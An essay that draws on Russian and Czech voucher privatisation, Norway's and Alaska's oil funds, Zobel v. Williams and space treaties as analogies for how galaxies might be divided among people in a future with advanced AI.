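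These sales explain only a small part of the concentration of ownership that followed, because vouchers bought so little at the auctions. In The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), a former adviser to the programme recalls that only 22 per cent of the shares in 16,000 large companies went to auction. Employees got about 40 per cent and managers a fifth. If the vouchers that people sold for cash bought a proportionate part of the auctioned shares, they bought

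0.30 × 22% = 6.6%

of the total. A ban on selling vouchers would have protected only about one share in 15. The funds did no better, since their stake in the companies was only about a quarter of their share of the vouchers, or some 6 per cent.

The larger cause was the political bargain reformers made to get privatisation past its opponents. Workers could choose between several schemes, and in 77.8 per cent of companies they chose the one that gave them and their managers 51 per cent of the votes. Managers then bought more shares from workers or at the auctions. Some also kept control by stopping workers from selling their shares. *Sellers of Shares to Voucher Funds* reports a survey in which 43.5 per cent of funds said that managers did this.

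The most famous fortunes came later, from a 1995 scheme in which bankers lent the government money it needed in return for temporary control of stakes in some of the largest state companies. Favoured insiders dominated the auctions, according to Wikipedia's *Privatization in Russia*, and when the government failed to repay the loans, the bankers in effect acquired the companies very cheaply. The scheme did not depend on citizens selling their vouchers.

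The Russian case is therefore a weaker argument against tradable shares than it first appears, because Russia auctioned only about a fifth of its large companies for vouchers, whereas *AI 2040* would distribute about nine-tenths of the claims on space widely. The case is a stronger warning about what people might concede to powerful groups to get any equal division at all. It also shows how cheaply people may sell a claim when they can't tell whether anyone will honour it.

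In Czechoslovakia, citizens paid about $35 for a book of points, which they could use to bid for shares or assign to an investment fund, but could not sell. Workers and managers got no special terms. Lieberman and Nellis (1995) report in *Russia* that the first wave transferred 1,491 companies in 1992 and 1993.

Many people gave up control anyway. *Participation in Voucher Privatization* surveyed about 1,400 Czechs. About 85 per cent had taken part in the first wave, and 57 per cent of those had put all their points into funds. More than half of the participants had sold none of the shares they received. A few large funds, many of them run by banks, still came to control much of industry. Some managers and fund owners moved valuable assets out of the companies for their own benefit, which Czechs called tunnelling.

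Czechoslovakia's vouchers couldn't be traded, but its financial regulation was also weak, so comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of allowing trade. But an owner who isn't allowed to sell her galaxy could still let a fund or an AI adviser run it, and whoever ran it would have most of the power.

### Oil money kept for later

Norway found a large oil field in 1969. Its parliament created a fund for the oil revenue in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund invests only abroad. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule to spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. At the end of 2024 the fund held nearly 20 trillion kroner, about $1.7 trillion, or roughly $310,000 per Norwegian.

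If Norway's oil fund earns 3 per cent a year and the government spends 3 per cent, later Norwegians inherit as much as present ones. If the government spends 4 per cent, the fund shrinks by about 1 per cent a year and halves in 69 years. The spending rule isn't part of the constitution, and it allows governments to spend more in a recession. Norwegians could have voted to spend the money, but they have left most of it alone for three decades.

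Generosity only partly explains why Norway saved its oil money. A rush of that money into a small economy would have raised wages and prices and hurt other exporters, so present Norwegians also gained from investing it abroad. They were already rich, and they still receive the returns. The decision also bound everyone, as the vote did in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, so nobody had to trust others to hold back too.

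A similar rule would be harder to write for galaxies, which earn no return. If each generation took 3 per cent of the remaining galaxies, half would be gone after 23 generations. A generation could leave later people as much as it received only by taking none, or by building something they valued as much as the galaxies it took.

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, and the state spent most of it within a few years. In reaction, voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The government may invest the principal but not spend it.

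Since 1982 Alaska has used some of the earnings of its Permanent Fund to pay an equal yearly dividend, which has ranged from $331 to $3,284. Anyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year and intends to stay can apply, and parents can apply for their children. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed the dividend, hoped it would give voters a personal reason to defend the fund.

This is a form of equal shares with no cut-off date. Alaskans own no saleable share of the fund, and they lose their claim if they leave the state. A child born long after the oil discovery receives as much as someone who lived there at the time. But each newcomer slightly reduces everyone else's dividend, and if digital minds also received shares, the same rule would bring back the race to multiply.

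### Rewards for those who came first

Alaska first planned to pay unequal dividends. Under a 1980 law, each adult would receive one unit, initially worth $50, for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. A person who had lived there since 1959 would get $1,050, and someone who had arrived a year earlier would get $50. Among lifelong residents, someone born in 1960 would get $100 more than someone born in 1962.

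Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the law by eight votes to one. Alaska had argued that it wanted to encourage people to stay, to promote careful management of the fund and to recognise residents' past contributions. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that paying people for past years, back to 1959, did nothing for the first two aims. He held that recognising past contributions was not a legitimate purpose for a state.

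Burger worried that if a state could reward length of residence with larger dividends, it might also vary taxes or university fees in the same way, and so divide its citizens into a growing number of permanent classes. Hubinger similarly fears a class division between present people and everyone who comes later. Under equal shares, the difference between those classes would be far larger than $1,000.

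The decision counts less against the past-contribution rule. Alaska's law counted only years of residence, so someone who had lived there since 1959 and contributed nothing would have received 21 times as much as a newcomer who had saved lives. A superintelligence could judge what each person had done. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the law was invalid, but she did not think that rewarding past contributions was always illegitimate.

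The Court was also applying a constitution that protects Americans who move from one state to another. The Court didn't require Alaska to save anything for people not yet born, so the state could have spent all the oil money on its existing residents, as long as it treated them equally.

### The law on owning space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Its second article forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. The treaty covers distant galaxies as well as the Moon, so countries would violate it if they divided space among themselves as Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands in the Treaty of Tordesillas. But any party may withdraw with a year's notice.

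The treaty doesn't mention private ownership of land in space, but most lawyers think it rules this out too, because governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do there, and no government could grant a title it didn't have. The treaty is less clear about materials removed from the ground.

Countries have tried to settle that question in opposite ways. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and bars anyone from owning the resources while they are in place. Its parties promise to set up an international system to manage mining when it is about to become feasible. The parties would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration. This combines versions of equal shares and the past-contribution rule. The agreement also requires "due regard"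 for the interests of present and future generations.

Fewer than 20 countries belong to the Moon Agreement, and none of the three leading space powers does. The agreement applies only within the solar system.

The United States took the other side in 2015 with the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act. The act allows American companies to own, use and sell water or minerals they extract in space, and states that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, likewise state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. More than 50 countries have now signed the accords, which are not legally binding and cover the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, but not other stars.

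The distinction between owning a place and owning what is taken from it works for small mines, just as a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea. But a company that took apart an entire asteroid would own everything that had been there. Someone who surrounded a star with solar panels would take only its light and could claim not to have appropriated the star, but nobody else could use it. None of these agreements determines whether that counts as extraction or appropriation, divides resources beyond the solar system, or specifies how much present people must leave.

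### How people later changed these divisions

| Division | Later change | Years until the change |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tordesillas, 1494 | Spain and Portugal replaced the line in 1750 and recognised much of Portugal's settlement beyond it | 256 |
| Homestead Act, 1862 | Congress ended most homesteading in 1934 | 72 |
| Russian loans for shares, 1995 | The government forced the sale of the main part of the oil company Yukos in 2004, and a state company took it over | 9 |
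| Norway's spending rule, 2001 | The government lowered the expected return from 4 to 3 per cent in 2017 | 16 |
| Alaska's equal dividend, 1982 | The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016 | 34 |

Even a division meant to last forever lasted only until enough powerful people wanted a different one. Immortal owners with AI guards might be able to prevent any such change, so the historical cases may lead us to underestimate the danger of the first division of the galaxies.

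Being able to revise a division didn't always help the people it had wronged. In 1750 Spain and Portugal redrew their border without asking the Guaraní, ordered seven of their mission towns to move, and sent armies when they resisted. The United States still hasn't returned the Black Hills to the Sioux. To correct an unfair division, later people needed power as well as time, and a division of the galaxies could leave future generations without either.

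The groups left out in these cases also existed already or were bound to have descendants. The owner of an empty galaxy could decide whether anyone would ever live there, a power that nobody at Tordesillas had over Brazil.
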